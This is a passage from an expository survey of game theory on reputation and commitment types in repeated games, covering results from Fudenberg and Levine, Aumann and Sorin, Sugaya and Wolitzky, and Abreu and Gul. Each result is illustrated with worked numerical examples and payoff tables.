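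Suppose a buyer gains 1 from high effort and loses 1 from low effort, so he trusts the seller if high effort is at least as likely as low effort. The seller's cost of high effort is either 0.2 or 0.6. If buyers knew the cost, she could average at most 0.8 or 0.4 in equilibrium, which is her payoff from high effort in every period. If she could commit to high effort in a random half of the periods, she would average 0.9 or 0.7.

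Pei proves that a very patient seller's highest equilibrium payoff is this commitment payoff times a factor below 1, which depends only on the lowest cost buyers consider possible. The seller with that cost gains nothing from the buyers' uncertainty, so her highest average payoff stays at 0.8. Her commitment payoff is 0.9, so the factor is 0.8/0.9, or 8/9. The seller with a cost of 0.6 can therefore reach about 0.62 instead of 0.4, however unlikely buyers think the lower cost is.

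She gets the extra payoff by sometimes betraying buyers who trust her. Each betrayal is evidence that her cost is high, and a patient seller has to betray many buyers to raise her average payoff noticeably. In the equilibria Pei constructs, the low-cost seller sometimes chooses low effort too, so a betrayal doesn't prove that the seller's cost is high, and the high-cost seller can rebuild her reputation afterwards.

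In any equilibrium that is best for the seller, no type behaves like the usual commitment type in such models, which randomises between high and low effort in every period. Pei suggests using results like this to judge which commitment types are plausible, by asking whether a player with reasonable payoffs would behave like them.

The list of types still matters, but the seller's best payoff depends on it only through the lowest cost that buyers consider possible. If buyers also consider a cost of 0.1 possible, however unlikely, the best average payoff for the seller with a cost of 0.6 rises to about 0.66. The modeller no longer has to specify a complete plan for an unusual player, and people can use evidence about costs to argue about the lowest plausible one.

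Pei's result is about the best equilibrium, however, and there are others in which buyers never trust the seller and she gets nothing. Adding commitment types wouldn't exclude these equilibria in this game, because buyers who never trust her don't find out what she would have done. (In games where both sides move at the same time, commitment types can guarantee a patient player a high payoff against short-lived opponents.)

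When both players are long-lived and equally patient, and each knows his own payoffs, a small doubt about one player's payoffs rules out very few equilibrium payoffs. Cripps and Thomas (2003), in *Some Asymptotic Results in Discounted Repeated Games of One-Sided Incomplete Information*, find that a result close to the folk theorem still holds in infinitely repeated games if one player has a small amount of private information. If the informed player is far more patient than the other, even a small doubt can change the set of equilibrium payoffs abruptly.

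*Repeated games with incomplete information on one side* (Pęski 2008) describes the set of equilibrium payoffs for equally patient players and any prior, when the informed player has two possible types and the possible payoffs vary enough. With enough patience, players can approximate any payoffs that meet two conditions. After every history, each player must expect an individually rational payoff, and neither type of the informed player may prefer to imitate the other. The informed player needs to reveal information in only a limited number of periods. *Repeated games with incomplete information and discounting* (Pęski 2014) gives an algorithm for finding all equilibrium payoffs in a wider class of games, including many in which several players have private information.

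## Predictions that do not depend on which other types are possible

A modeller can answer objections to their choice of types by proving that a prediction holds whenever players give some small probability to one particular type, whatever else they consider possible. Nobody then has to agree on the full list of types. Cooperation supported by a grim cooperator is not such a prediction, because a large enough chance of unconditional cooperators can make it break down.

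### One committed action and short-lived opponents

Suppose two players each choose between standards A and B. Both want to match, but they prefer different standards.

| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses A** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses B** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Fudenberg and Levine (1989) found a prediction of this kind for a patient player 1 who meets a new player 2 in every period. Suppose each player 2 has seen all earlier moves and starts with a probability of 0.01 that player 1 is a type who always chooses A. She cares only about the current period, so she chooses B only if she thinks the chance of A is at most 3/4. Each time she chooses B and player 1 chooses A, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of that type by at least 4/3. The probability can't exceed 1, so this can happen at most 16 times, however the players 2 divide the other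 0.99 among other types. A normal player 1 can therefore get 3 in all but at most 16 periods by always choosing A, and he won't accept less in any equilibrium. With a discount factor of 0.999, he averages at least 2.95. The argument fails if player 2 is long-lived, because she may choose B even when she is sure that A comes next, for fear of what player 1 would do later if she didn't.

Player 1's Stackelberg payoff, the most he could get by committing publicly to one action, is 3. Manea points out in *Reputation* that without the committed type, a folk theorem holds for this setting too, and player 1 could end up with little more than his minimax value, which is 3/4 here.

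The count of 16 doesn't require the players to know each other's plans. *A 'Reputation' Refinement without Equilibrium* (Watson, 1993) drops the assumption of equilibrium, and *On "Reputation" Refinements with Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Watson and Battigalli, 1997) also lets players hold different beliefs. In the example, each player 2 has to choose a best reply to her beliefs and give the committed type at least some minimum probability. If player 1 believes this about them, he expects nearly 3 from always choosing A. But the result doesn't hold for every combination of beliefs. If each player 2 expected a normal player 1 to choose A until her own turn and then switch to B, all of them would choose B, even though each gave the committed type a probability of 1 per cent.

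The bound on a patient player's payoff does not determine his actions. *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games* (Li and Pei, 2021) derives the lowest frequency with which he can choose the committed action in equilibrium. Suppose a seller gets 1 from high effort and 1.5 from low effort when buyers trust her, and 0 from low effort when they don't. Buyers trust her if the chance of high effort is at least 1/2. If she is patient, a small chance that she always makes high effort guarantees her an average of nearly 1. She also averages 1 if buyers trust her in 80 per cent of periods, and she makes high effort in half of those and low effort the rest of the time. By Li and Pei's formula, 40 per cent is therefore the lowest frequency of high effort possible in equilibrium.

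Shorter memories can close this gap. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (Pei 2023) studies buyers who see only how often the seller chose each action in her last few periods. Its results cover a class of games that includes this one if high effort costs the seller more when buyers don't trust her. In these games, she still secures her commitment payoff even if buyers see only one period. If their memory is short enough, she also makes high effort in almost all periods of every equilibrium. Buyers with a long memory who see one lapse among many good periods still expect high effort today, so they keep trusting her, and she can lapse regularly.

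### Two long-lived players

If player 2 is long-lived, a weaker guarantee remains. In *Reputation in perturbed repeated games*, Thomas, Cripps and Schmidt (1996) prove that if player 1 might, with positive probability, be a type who always plays the same pure action, then player 1's payoff has a lower bound in every Nash equilibrium, whatever other types are possible. This result holds when player 1 is far more patient than player 2. If they are equally patient, the near folk theorem of Cripps and Thomas applies instead.

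Let *a* be the committed action and *m* player 2's minimax value. The bound is

min *u*₁(*a*, *s*), over all replies *s* with *u*₂(*a*, *s*) ≥ *m*,

where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the stage payoffs and *s* may be a random choice. To find it, list every reply to *a* that gives player 2 at least her minimax value, and take the one that is worst for player 1. Fudenberg and Levine's bound has the same form, but only player 2's best replies are on the list.

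In the game of standards, player 1 can hold player 2 to a payoff of 3/4 by choosing A with probability 3/4, since A then gives her 3/4 and B gives her 3 × 1/4, which is the same. Against a player who always chooses A, she gets 1 from A and 0 from B, so she has to choose A at least three quarters of the time to get her minimax value. Player 1 therefore gets at least 3 × 3/4, or 2.25. This bound is lower than the 3 he could secure against short-lived opponents, but it rules out two thirds of the range between his own minimax value and 3.

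The bound holds because player 2 eventually expects player 1 to play A for as long as she keeps to her own plan, and she won't keep to a plan that gives her less than she could secure without player 1's help. She may still accept much less than her best reply would give her, because she doesn't know what would happen if she tried it.

Suppose the equilibrium has player 2 choose A in slightly more than three quarters of the periods and B in the rest. Besides the committed type, there is a type who chooses A as long as she follows this pattern and holds her payoff to 3/4 if she breaks it. If she is patient and thinks the second type much more likely, she follows the pattern. Both types then choose A in every period, so she never learns which one she faces. Player 1's average payoff is close to 2.25, so no higher bound can hold for every list of types. Thomas and colleagues also show that committed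 types whose plans are finitely complicated and react to what player 2 does can't improve the bound. She would have to depart from her own plan to learn how such a type reacts, and other types can make that risky.

The bound reaches the Stackelberg payoff if the best committed action also holds player 2 to her minimax value, because any reply other than a best reply would then give her less than that value. In a game of common interest, even a very bad reply may still give her at least her minimax value. The bound is also disappointing in the prisoner's dilemma, the game for which Kreps and colleagues introduced commitment types. If player 1 always cooperates, player 2 gets at least her minimax value of 1 from either action, and he gets 0 if she defects. If he always defects, she has to defect as well to get her minimax value, and he gets 1. The bound therefore guarantees player 1 only his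 own minimax value, and the outcome still depends on which other types are possible.

### Mixed actions and doubtful signals

Even against short-lived opponents, the guarantee can fail if player 1's type directly affects the opponents' payoffs. An ethical firm might make high effort except when a worker is ill, and its customers would see this as a random mixture of high and lower effort. If customers care only about effort, the mixing makes little difference, because a firm can build a reputation for a mixture as well as for a single action. Pei (2021), in *Reputation for Playing Mixed Actions*, shows that the mixing can matter a lot if customers also care about something only the firm knows, such as whether its product is safe.

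In Pei's example, customers choose between a good product and two mediocre ones. The table gives a customer's payoffs when the firm exerts high effort.

| Type of firm | Relative probability | Good product | Mediocre product 1 | Mediocre product 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Committed** | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Strategic, first kind** | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| **Strategic, second kind** | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

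The guarantee is for a normal firm with the same product as the committed one. If the committed firm always makes high effort, a patient normal firm gets a payoff of at least 1 in every equilibrium. If the committed firm instead makes intermediate effort with some tiny probability, there is an equilibrium in which the normal firm gets only 0.5, however patient it is.

In that equilibrium, the first kind of strategic firm starts with high effort and the second kind with intermediate effort. Weighted by the relative probabilities, the good product is worth 3 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 6 before customers have seen anything, and each mediocre product is worth 4.5. If customers see high effort in the first period, they rule out the second kind of strategic firm. The good product is then worth slightly less than 4.5, because the committed firm might have chosen intermediate effort. Mediocre product 1 is still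 worth 4.5, so customers switch to it. If they see intermediate effort, the firm is almost certainly of the second kind, and customers switch to mediocre product 2. Low effort would show that the firm isn't committed. From the second period on, both kinds of strategic firm copy the committed firm's mixture, and customers learn nothing more.

A normal firm that imitates the committed one can therefore persuade customers about its effort without persuading them to buy the good product. This can't happen if the committed firm always makes high effort, because high effort then never makes a strategic firm more likely relative to the committed one. If the committed firm mixes, the normal firm's guarantee depends on how likely the other types are, a dependence that Fudenberg and Levine had removed.

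Their argument that one possible committed type is enough also requires opponents to interpret what they see correctly. In *The fragility of reputation effects* (Vong, 2026), short-lived players are uncertain about how signals relate to actions as well as about player 1's type. A vanishingly small and mistaken doubt that commitment explains the signals can remove the reputation effect completely. A patient player 1 then gets no more than the upper limit on his payoff when everyone knows he is strategic.

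### Defectors in a large population

In a large population, the possibility of one simple type can rule out cooperation. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, study games such as an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players meet in random pairs without knowing whom they face. If everyone is certain to be normal and is patient enough, the threat of contagion can sustain cooperation. A player who sees a defection starts defecting against everyone, and the prospect of defection spreading this way deters the first one. Sugaya and Wolitzky add a type who always defects and prove that in large populations normal players almost always defect too, however patient they are.

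Their condition is that the number of these defectors has a smooth distribution. A normal player gives a probability to each possible number of defectors among the others. Shifting this distribution up by one gives a second distribution, and Δ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of numbers. The distribution is smooth if Δ goes to zero as the population grows. If each player is a defector with the same independent probability, Δ is the probability of the most likely number of defectors among the others.

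Smoothness matters because a normal player can copy the defectors. To everyone else, the population then behaves as if it contained one more true defector. If the others can't predict whether there will be 99 defectors or 100, they can't react much to the extra one, so the copier gets nearly what a true defector gets. A true defector earns at least 1 more than another player in the same population for each period in which that player cooperates. Normal players are therefore willing to refrain from copying the defectors only if they hardly ever have to cooperate.

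An earlier version, *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020), gives a simple bound for the prisoner's dilemma. With payoffs of 5, 0, 6 and 1, normal players receive at most 1 + 20Δ on average. The table assumes each player is a defector with probability 0.01.

| Population | Δ | Highest possible average for normal players |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.126 | 3.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.040 | 1.8 |
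| 1,000,000 | 0.004 | 1.08 |

In the largest population, the proportion of defectors is almost certain but their number is very uncertain, and only uncertainty about the number matters here. If everyone knew there were exactly ten defectors, Δ would be 1 and the bound would exclude nothing, because an eleventh defector would be noticed. The bound is also useless for two players, so it doesn't contradict Fudenberg and Maskin's examples.

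In both theories, normal players imitate the unusual type, but for opposite reasons. Fudenberg and Maskin's normal players imitate a grim cooperator because deviating would change how their opponents treat them. In the large population, normal players imitate a defector because one player's defection has almost no effect on how others behave. Folk theorems depend on players responding to what an individual does, and uncertainty about the number of defectors makes one player's defection hard to detect.

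This result comes close to a prediction that needs only one type. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that it still holds if other players are committed to other plans, however complicated, with an allowance for what those players do themselves. If 2 per cent of the population is committed, half to constant defection and half to grim cooperation, the allowance is at most 0.08 in the average payoff, so the grim cooperators can't sustain cooperation. To avoid this conclusion, a modeller has to deny that some unpredictable number of people always defect, which is much harder than denying that anyone is committed to a particular unequal bargain.

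It is easier to change the setting than to rule out the defector type. Players can form smaller groups, which are less likely to contain a defector. If they can recognise one another, they can punish defectors individually, but news of who has defected spreads slowly. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that cooperation without communication is still impossible if (1 − δ)√*N* is large, where δ is the discount factor and *N* is the population. If players can talk before each match and share lists of known defectors, cooperation is possible if (1 − δ) log *N* is small. For a population of 10,000, √*N* is 100 and log *N* is about 9, so communication greatly reduces the patience required.

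Recognition doesn't help in every game. *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) extends the negative result to games where players can reward and punish each other individually, provided the committed action always earns more than the population's average. So voluntary contributions to a public good fail in large populations if some people never contribute, even if the others can reward particular players with money.

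### Equilibria that survive every small perturbation

Marlats counted an outcome as robust if some nearby game supported it. Chassang and Takahashi (2011), in *Robustness to incomplete information in repeated games*, use a much stronger requirement. In any period of their infinitely repeated games, payoffs may change with a small probability, and players may have different information about the change. An equilibrium is robust if, under every sufficiently small perturbation of this kind, the game still has an equilibrium in which players almost always act as they did in the original one after every history.

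Grim trigger, which punishes any defection with permanent defection, can fail this test even when δ is above 1/5, the minimum for it to be an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma. In one example, δ = 1/4 and a number from 1 to 1,000 is drawn at random before each period. If the number is 1,000, player 1 gets a large reward for defecting. Otherwise the payoffs are normal. Player 1 sees the number, while player 2 sees either the same number or the one below it, with equal probability.

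If she sees 999, there is an even chance that the true number is 1,000 and that he will defect. The table shows what each action is then worth to her, relative to permanent mutual defection and including all later periods.

| Her action | His action | Grim trigger | Selective punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 5.33 | 5.33 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 5 | 5.08 |
| Cooperates | Defects | −1 | 0.58 |
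| Defects | Defects | 0 | 0 |

With grim trigger, cooperating is worth 2.17 on average and defecting 2.5, so she defects. When player 1 sees 999, there is therefore at least an even chance that she will defect, so he defects too. This gives her a reason to defect when she sees 998, and the same reasoning continues down to 1, so a temptation that arises once in 1,000 periods prevents cooperation in all of them.

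The last column is for a milder strategy. A player who defects alone has to cooperate in the next period while the other defects, and then both return to cooperation. If both depart from the plan in the same period, they defect forever. The punishment compensates the victim of a defection, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does, and the chain of fears can't start. Chassang and Takahashi call this selective punishment and generally let it last for a random number of periods, though one is enough here. They prove that the strategy survives every small perturbation, not only this one, whenever it is a strict equilibrium, meaning that any departure makes a player worse off. In this prisoner's dilemma, some version of it survives for every δ above 1/5, while grim trigger survives only above 1/3.

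Chassang and Takahashi check any equilibrium one period at a time. They add the value of future play to the current payoffs, as in the table, and ask whether the prescribed actions are robust in the resulting one-shot game. For two players with two actions each, the prescribed actions are robust roughly when each is the better choice against an opponent who is equally likely to take either action.

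Cooperation can fail to be robust under any strategy, not only grim trigger. Suppose a lone cooperator gets −7 instead of 0, and δ is 1/2. Grim trigger is still an equilibrium when everyone knows the payoffs, because a lone cooperator's loss doesn't affect the temptation to defect first. But selective punishment would require the offender to cooperate while the other player defects, which gives him 8 less than mutual defection. Future cooperation could make up at most about 4.3 of that loss. Chassang and Takahashi prove that if no equilibrium can get a player to cooperate while the other defects, permanent defection is the only robust equilibrium.

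The perturbations in this test are short-lived. Chassang and Takahashi assume that they are drawn independently in each period, or that past private information becomes public quickly, so a player can't use them to build a lasting reputation. The test therefore doesn't cover the case Fudenberg and Maskin introduced, in which there is a small chance that a player is permanently committed.

The test also excludes more strategies than outcomes. If one player cooperates while the other defects in some equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, essentially every equilibrium payoff survives. Such an equilibrium always exists when the players are sufficiently patient, so requiring robustness to every such perturbation then rules out almost none of the folk theorem's payoffs.

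## Type spaces limited by memory or computability

A modeller can admit every strategy in some natural class instead of picking the unusual types one by one, and then try to prove that normal players behave the same way whatever probabilities those strategies have. The modeller then has to defend only the choice of class. The main attempts limit what unusual players can remember or compute, and they concern games in which both players want the same outcome.

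### Opponents with short memories

Aumann and Sorin study two-player games of common interests, in which one pair of payoffs is better for both players than every other pair. This is their simplest example.

| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses A** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both players would like to choose A together, but both choosing B in every period is also an equilibrium. The prisoner's dilemma is not a game of common interests, because each player prefers defecting alone to mutual cooperation.

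Each player is normal with probability 1 − ε and otherwise an automaton with bounded recall, whose next move depends only on the opponent's last few moves. Tit for tat has a recall of one, and a player who always takes the same action has a recall of zero. A grim cooperator is excluded because his next move depends on whether the opponent has ever defected. The modeller may set any limit on recall, even zero, and any probabilities for the automata, as long as for each action, the automaton that always takes it has positive probability.

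Aumann and Sorin prove that if ε is small and either the game is long or the players discount only slightly, the game has an equilibrium in pure strategies, where normal players don't randomise. Every such equilibrium gives both players close to their best payoff.

### Why a short memory makes it safe to experiment

Suppose the normal players of the A and B game plan to choose B throughout, and the automata have recall of at most one. Player 1 considers pretending to be the automaton that always chooses A.

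When player 2 sees A in period 1, she knows that she is facing an automaton, since a normal player 1 would have chosen B for certain. She wants to learn which automaton it is. In period 2 she sees its reply to the B she chose in period 1. If she chooses A in period 2, she sees its reply to that in period 3, and from period 4 she knows how it will respond to anything. She loses at most 2 in each of periods 2 and 3 because she does not yet know this. She may lose another 2 in period 4, because the automaton is still responding to her last experiment. In total, she therefore earns at most 6 less than she could have if she had known the automaton from the start.

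Her equilibrium plan must do at least as well as this experiment, so its expected shortfall is also at most 6. If one automaton in a hundred always chooses A, her shortfall against that one is at most 600. She loses 2 each time she fails to match its A, so she fails at most 300 times. In a game of 10,000 periods, player 1 can therefore average at least 1.94 against a normal player 2 by always choosing A. The original plan of choosing B throughout gives player 1 an average of only 1, so it is not an equilibrium.

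The value of ε only has to be small enough for player 1 to ignore the chance of meeting an automaton. It doesn't affect player 2's response, because after the surprise in period 1 only the odds among the automata matter to her. Those odds also affect how long the game must be. If the automaton that always chooses A were a hundred times rarer, the limit of 300 failures would rise to 30,000.

A longer memory takes longer to explore. With two actions and a recall of ℓ, player 2 can try all 2^ℓ sequences of ℓ moves and identify the automaton's rule within ℓ2^ℓ + 1 periods, which is 161 for a recall of five and 10,241 for a recall of ten. These numbers are large, but they don't grow with the length of the game, and the automaton retains none of her moves for more than ℓ periods.

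### What fails without each condition

Aumann and Sorin list six conditions and argue that each is essential. Some of them are easy to check in the A and B game. Both players choosing B remains an equilibrium if the game isn't repeated, if there are no automata, or if the automata don't include every constant action. For instance, if the only automaton always chooses B, player 1 has no automaton to imitate when he chooses A, so player 2 may ignore that choice.

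The condition of common interests is necessary because two players with different favourite outcomes could each use the same trick. Suppose they get 2 and 1 if they meet at A, 1 and 2 if they meet at B, and nothing otherwise. Their average payoffs add up to at most 3, so at least one of them gets no more than 1.5. That player could get more by pretending to be an automaton committed to his favourite action, because the other would give in. So no pure-strategy equilibrium exists when the game is long, ε is small and the automata include every strategy with a recall of at most one. Aumann and Sorin conjecture, "with some trepidation", that pure-strategy equilibria fail to exist in general when no single outcome is at least as good for both players as all the others.

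Bounded recall is the most surprising condition. Limiting the complexity of the automata (their number of internal states) is not enough, although it first seemed to be. Aumann and Sorin show this using a game with three actions.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **C** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Besides the constant automata, they admit a vindictive one, which chooses A until its opponent has chosen A and then chooses C forever. Two states are enough for this permanent punishment. Suppose the normal players plan to choose B throughout, and player 1 chooses A instead. Player 2 now thinks that he is either the automaton that always chooses A or the vindictive one. If she stays with B, she gets 1 per period from either. If she switches to A, she gets 3 per period from the constant automaton, but from the vindictive one she gets 3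 once and then 0. In a long game she stays with B if the vindictive automaton is more than about twice as likely as the constant one. Player 1 would then get 1 instead of 2 by choosing A, so he doesn't try it, and both players keep getting 2 per period although they could get 3.

A player with a memory of one period can still hold a grudge if he remembers his own move as well as his opponent's, by following the rule "choose C if I chose C last time or my opponent chose A, and otherwise choose A". Aumann and Sorin, who write that "People must be willing to forget past grievances", therefore count only the opponent's moves as recall. The theorem fails with three players because two of them can similarly use each other's actions to maintain a grudge against the third.

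The last condition, that players don't randomise, excludes many equilibria even in very simple games. Suppose both players get 1 if both choose A and 0 otherwise. In one equilibrium of the 1,000-period game, each normal player picks A or B in period 1 with nearly equal odds. If they pick the same action, both choose A from then on. If only player 1 picks A, he continues with A while player 2 has to choose B until halfway through the game. If she switches to A earlier, a normal player 1 punishes her by choosing B until the end. If only player 2 picks A, the roles are reversed. The players pick different actions about half the time and then lose about half of the payoff, so each averages about 0.75 per period.

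Player 2 accepts the wait because she learned almost nothing from player 1's initial A. With ε at 1 per cent and both constant automata equally likely, the chance that he is an automaton is still about 1 per cent. Switching early yields her about 1 if player 1 is normal and about 1,000 if he is an automaton, or 11 in expectation, while waiting yields about 500. Similar constructions support every average between 0 and 1. In the earlier argument, player 1 could make a single unexpected move to prove that he wasn't normal, but when normal players randomise, neither A nor B is unexpected.

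### Signalling among computer programs

*Cooperation and Effective Computability* (Anderlini and Sabourian, 1995) allows a much larger class of strategies, those that a computer program can carry out. Programs may have long memories, so they can punish a move made long ago. The theorem covers infinitely repeated two-player games of common interests in which players care only about their long-run average payoff. Normal players also choose programs, and each might play a different one by mistake. If the distribution of these mistakes is computable and covers a large enough set of programs, only the best pair of payoffs survives as the mistakes become rare.

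*Cooperation and Computability in N-Player Games* (Anderlini and Sabourian, 1997), the version for more players, describes how a player can signal that he will cooperate. His program goes through a list of the unusual programs that might take the cooperative action and later abandon it. In each period it simulates what the next program on the list would do now, and rules that program out by doing something else. It also makes at least one move that a normal player wouldn't make. Once the remaining programs are together much less likely than the signalling program, it cooperates forever.

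For example, suppose the signalling program has a probability of 0.001 among the unusual programs. After 40 periods, the untested remainder of the list might have a total probability of 0.00001. By Bayes' rule, the opponent is then at least 99 per cent sure that cooperation will last, and her best reply is to cooperate too. The program needs its own probability to determine when to stop signalling, and that probability depends on its own code. By a theorem of computability theory, a program can refer to its own code.

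The argument requires that a program can compute the probability of each unusual program and approximate the total probability of those on the list. Every unusual program must also either produce a move after every possible history or never produce one. Like Aumann and Sorin, Anderlini and Sabourian don't let players randomise over their strategies. But their result extends to any finite number of players, though not to infinitely many. The players signal one after another, each knowing that the next will respond by signalling too. A related result by Anderlini (1995), in *Communication, Computability and Common Interest Games*, replaces repetition with a round of free communication before a game played only once.

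One drawback of computable strategies is that some have no computable best reply. According to *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* (1996), this happens in many discounted games, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Anderlini and Sabourian concede that choosing an optimal program may itself be uncomputable, so they prefer not to think of their players as deliberately choosing one.

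### Alter egos of the cooperative types

A program can distinguish itself from others only by acting differently. Evans and Thomas (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment*, use this to construct types that no signal can rule out. For any cooperative type of player 1 and any sequence of actions for player 2, the type has an alter ego that acts exactly like it as long as player 2 follows the sequence, and holds her to her minimax value forever once she deviates from it.

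In the three-action game, suppose the normal players always choose B and each cooperative type has an alter ego that is nine times as likely. Player 1 can send any signal he likes and then choose A forever. Player 2 gets 1 per period if she stays with B. If she switches to A, she can expect at most about 0.3 per period, because the chance that she is facing the cooperative type rather than its alter ego is only 1 in 10. She therefore stays with B whatever signal he sends.

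Evans and Thomas prove that the mere possibility of unusual types can guarantee cooperation only if some of those types are willing to punish in essentially every period. A type that relents every tenth period isn't harsh enough. This remains true if the types must be computable, since a program can easily be turned into its alter ego.

Evans and Thomas trace Anderlini and Sabourian's result to the condition that unusual programs must produce a move either always or never. This condition excludes the alter ego of a program that never produces a move, because the alter ego would have to start producing moves once player 2 departed. If such programs were possible, a signalling program could get stuck simulating one that never finishes. Evans and Thomas see no good reason for the exclusion, arguing that if player 2 may believe that her opponent uses some program, the modeller shouldn't forbid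 her to believe that he uses a slightly modified version of it.

Their own solution is a single, very harsh type. He cooperates until player 2 fails to cooperate. If she fails in period *t*, he punishes her until her average payoff since the start is certain to be below 1/*t*, and then he cooperates again. In the three-action game, where C is the punishment, a failure in period 10 leads to 291 periods of C, and a failure in period 100 leads to 29,901.

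Player 2 gets a long-run average of 0 from this type if she never gives in. After enough punishment, she becomes almost certain that resisting will only bring more punishment. If the probability of facing this type is 0.001, giving in is worth at least 0.003 per period, so she gives in, even if she thinks he is unlikely to cooperate in return. Therefore, when randomising can't make the punishment harsher, every Nash equilibrium, including those with randomisation, is close to the best outcome, whatever other types are possible.

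This proof requires players who don't discount at all, because the punishments keep getting longer. Evans and Thomas leave open whether some version works for equally patient players who discount.

### When only a cooperative type is possible

A type who always takes the cooperative action is a more natural candidate than this harsh type, but it can be of little use in games of common interests. Thomas and Cripps (1997), in *Reputation and Perfection in Repeated Common Interest Games*, consider equally patient players, only one of whom might be such a type. In a wide class of these games, the player who might be this type can still end up close to her minimax value as discounting and the probability of the type both go to zero, even if her opponent believes only credible threats.

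An equilibrium without that last requirement shows part of the problem. Suppose that in the three-action game there is a 1 per cent chance that player 1 is committed to always choosing A. A normal player 1 also always chooses A, while player 2 chooses B once every 20 periods and C otherwise. If either departs from this plan, the other responds with C forever, except that the committed type continues with A. Both average only 0.05, just above their minimax value of 0. If player 2 switched to A, she would get 3 once and then keep getting it only if player 1 were committed, an expected payoff of about 0.03 per period. If she is patient, this is worse than following the plan, so she doesn't switch.

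Aumann and Sorin's theorem excludes this equilibrium because the theorem requires uncertainty about both players' types. If player 2 might also be an automaton that always chooses A, she can switch to A and player 1 will believe she is that automaton. His best reply is then to continue with A instead of punishing her.

Requiring threats to be credible is also enough to exclude it. After player 2 has switched to A, a normal player 1 would rather continue with A than punish her, because she would take him for the committed type and both would get 3 from then on. The same reasoning rules out any such threat in this game as long as player 1 doesn't randomise. The first time he was supposed to stop choosing A, he could choose it once more and convince her that he is the committed type. The low payoffs that Thomas and Cripps find under credible threats must therefore involve randomisation in a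 game like this one. If a normal player 1 sometimes chooses A and sometimes punishes, each further A raises her belief that he is committed only gradually, so he can't convince her quickly.

The difference from Aumann and Sorin's result thus comes mainly from randomisation. Slight discounting doesn't explain it, since Aumann and Sorin allow that too. Removing discounting altogether wouldn't be enough either. Thomas and Cripps (1995), in *Reputation and Commitment in Two-Person Repeated Games Without Discounting*, prove that a type committed to a constant action, pure or mixed, still guarantees a minimum payoff when players don't discount, whatever other types are possible. But they also show that no higher payoff can be guaranteed, and in the three-action game this minimum is 0. Player 2 can answer A with C and still get at least her minimax value, while player 1 gets 0.

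### Choosing a class instead of a type

The three results that do lead to cooperation need different assumptions.

| | Must be possible | Must be excluded | Discounting | Randomised equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aumann and Sorin** | Every constant action | Automata with long memories | Slight | Excluded |
| **Anderlini and Sabourian** | A large set of programs | Programs that produce a move after only some histories | None | Excluded |
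| **Evans and Thomas** | One harsh type | Nothing | None | Allowed |

Admitting a whole class of types leaves the modeller with fewer choices. He no longer has to choose the unusual player's plan, and in a sufficiently long game the odds within the class don't matter. But he still has to choose the class, and the outcome can depend on which types he leaves out. The grim cooperator, who sustains cooperation in Fudenberg and Maskin's prisoner's dilemma, needs more memory than Aumann and Sorin's class allows. In Aumann and Sorin's three-action game, a similar grudge-holder keeps the players from reaching the best outcome.

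The result may not require excluding such types completely. In the three-action game, cooperation is at risk only if the vindictive automaton is about twice as likely as the constant one. Aumann and Sorin think their proofs would probably still work with a small proportion of automata with long memories, but they had not checked this, and they warn that the permitted proportion might depend on the length of the game. A modeller who admits some vindictive types would therefore have to justify their probability again.

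Even so, evidence about how long people hold grudges is easier to find than evidence about the chance that someone is committed to one particular plan. But the restriction to common interests limits the use of such evidence. When players disagree about which outcome is best, as in the game with two favourites, even assuming a population of forgetful automata yields no prediction, because no pure-strategy equilibrium exists.

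## Types selected by evolution, by choice or by bargaining

Players who divide a fixed sum always disagree about which outcome is best, so results that rely on common interests don't apply to them. In bargaining models, the modeller instead allows for every fixed demand that an unusual player might make, and the normal players choose which demands to imitate.

### Bargaining with someone who may never give way

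In *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000), two players divide a surplus of 1. Each player has a small probability of being an insistent type, who always demands the same share and never accepts less. At the start, both players state a demand, and normal players may state the demand of an insistent type. If the two demands add up to more than 1, each player waits for the other to concede and accept what is left.

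Suppose player 1 demands 0.6 and player 2 demands 0.7. Each has a probability of 0.01 of being insistent on that demand, and both discount the future at a rate of 0.1 per month. Player 2 gets 0.4 if she concedes and 0.7 if he does. Waiting costs her 0.04 per month, which is the interest on the 0.4 she could have now. She is willing either to wait or to concede only if he concedes at a rate of 0.04/0.3, or 0.133 per month. If α₁ and α₂ are the demands and *r*ⱼ is the discount rate of player *i*'s opponent, player *i* concedes at the rate

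λᵢ = *r*ⱼ(1 − αᵢ)/(α₁ + α₂ − 1).

By this formula, player 2 concedes at a rate of 0.1. Her rate is lower because player 1 would get only 0.3 by conceding, so he loses less by waiting, and a smaller chance that she will concede is enough to keep him waiting.

Only normal players concede, so the longer a player holds out, the more likely it seems that the player is insistent. At these rates, player 1's probability of being insistent would rise from 0.01 to 1 in 34.5 months, and player 2's in 46.1. In equilibrium, both must reach 1 at the same moment. If player 1 reached 1 first, a normal player 2 would give up at that moment, so a normal player 1 would not have conceded just before it. Player 2 therefore concedes immediately with a probability of 0.68. If she doesn't, her probability of being insistent jumps from 0.01 to 0.032, and both players' probabilities then reach 1 after 34.5 months.

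Abreu and Gul prove that this is the only equilibrium. Player 2's chance of conceding at once is 1 minus the fourth root of the probability of insistence, so it tends to 1 as both insistent types become rarer.

| Probability of each insistent type | Player 2 concedes at once | Normal player 1 expects | Normal player 2 expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 68% | 0.51 | 0.40 |
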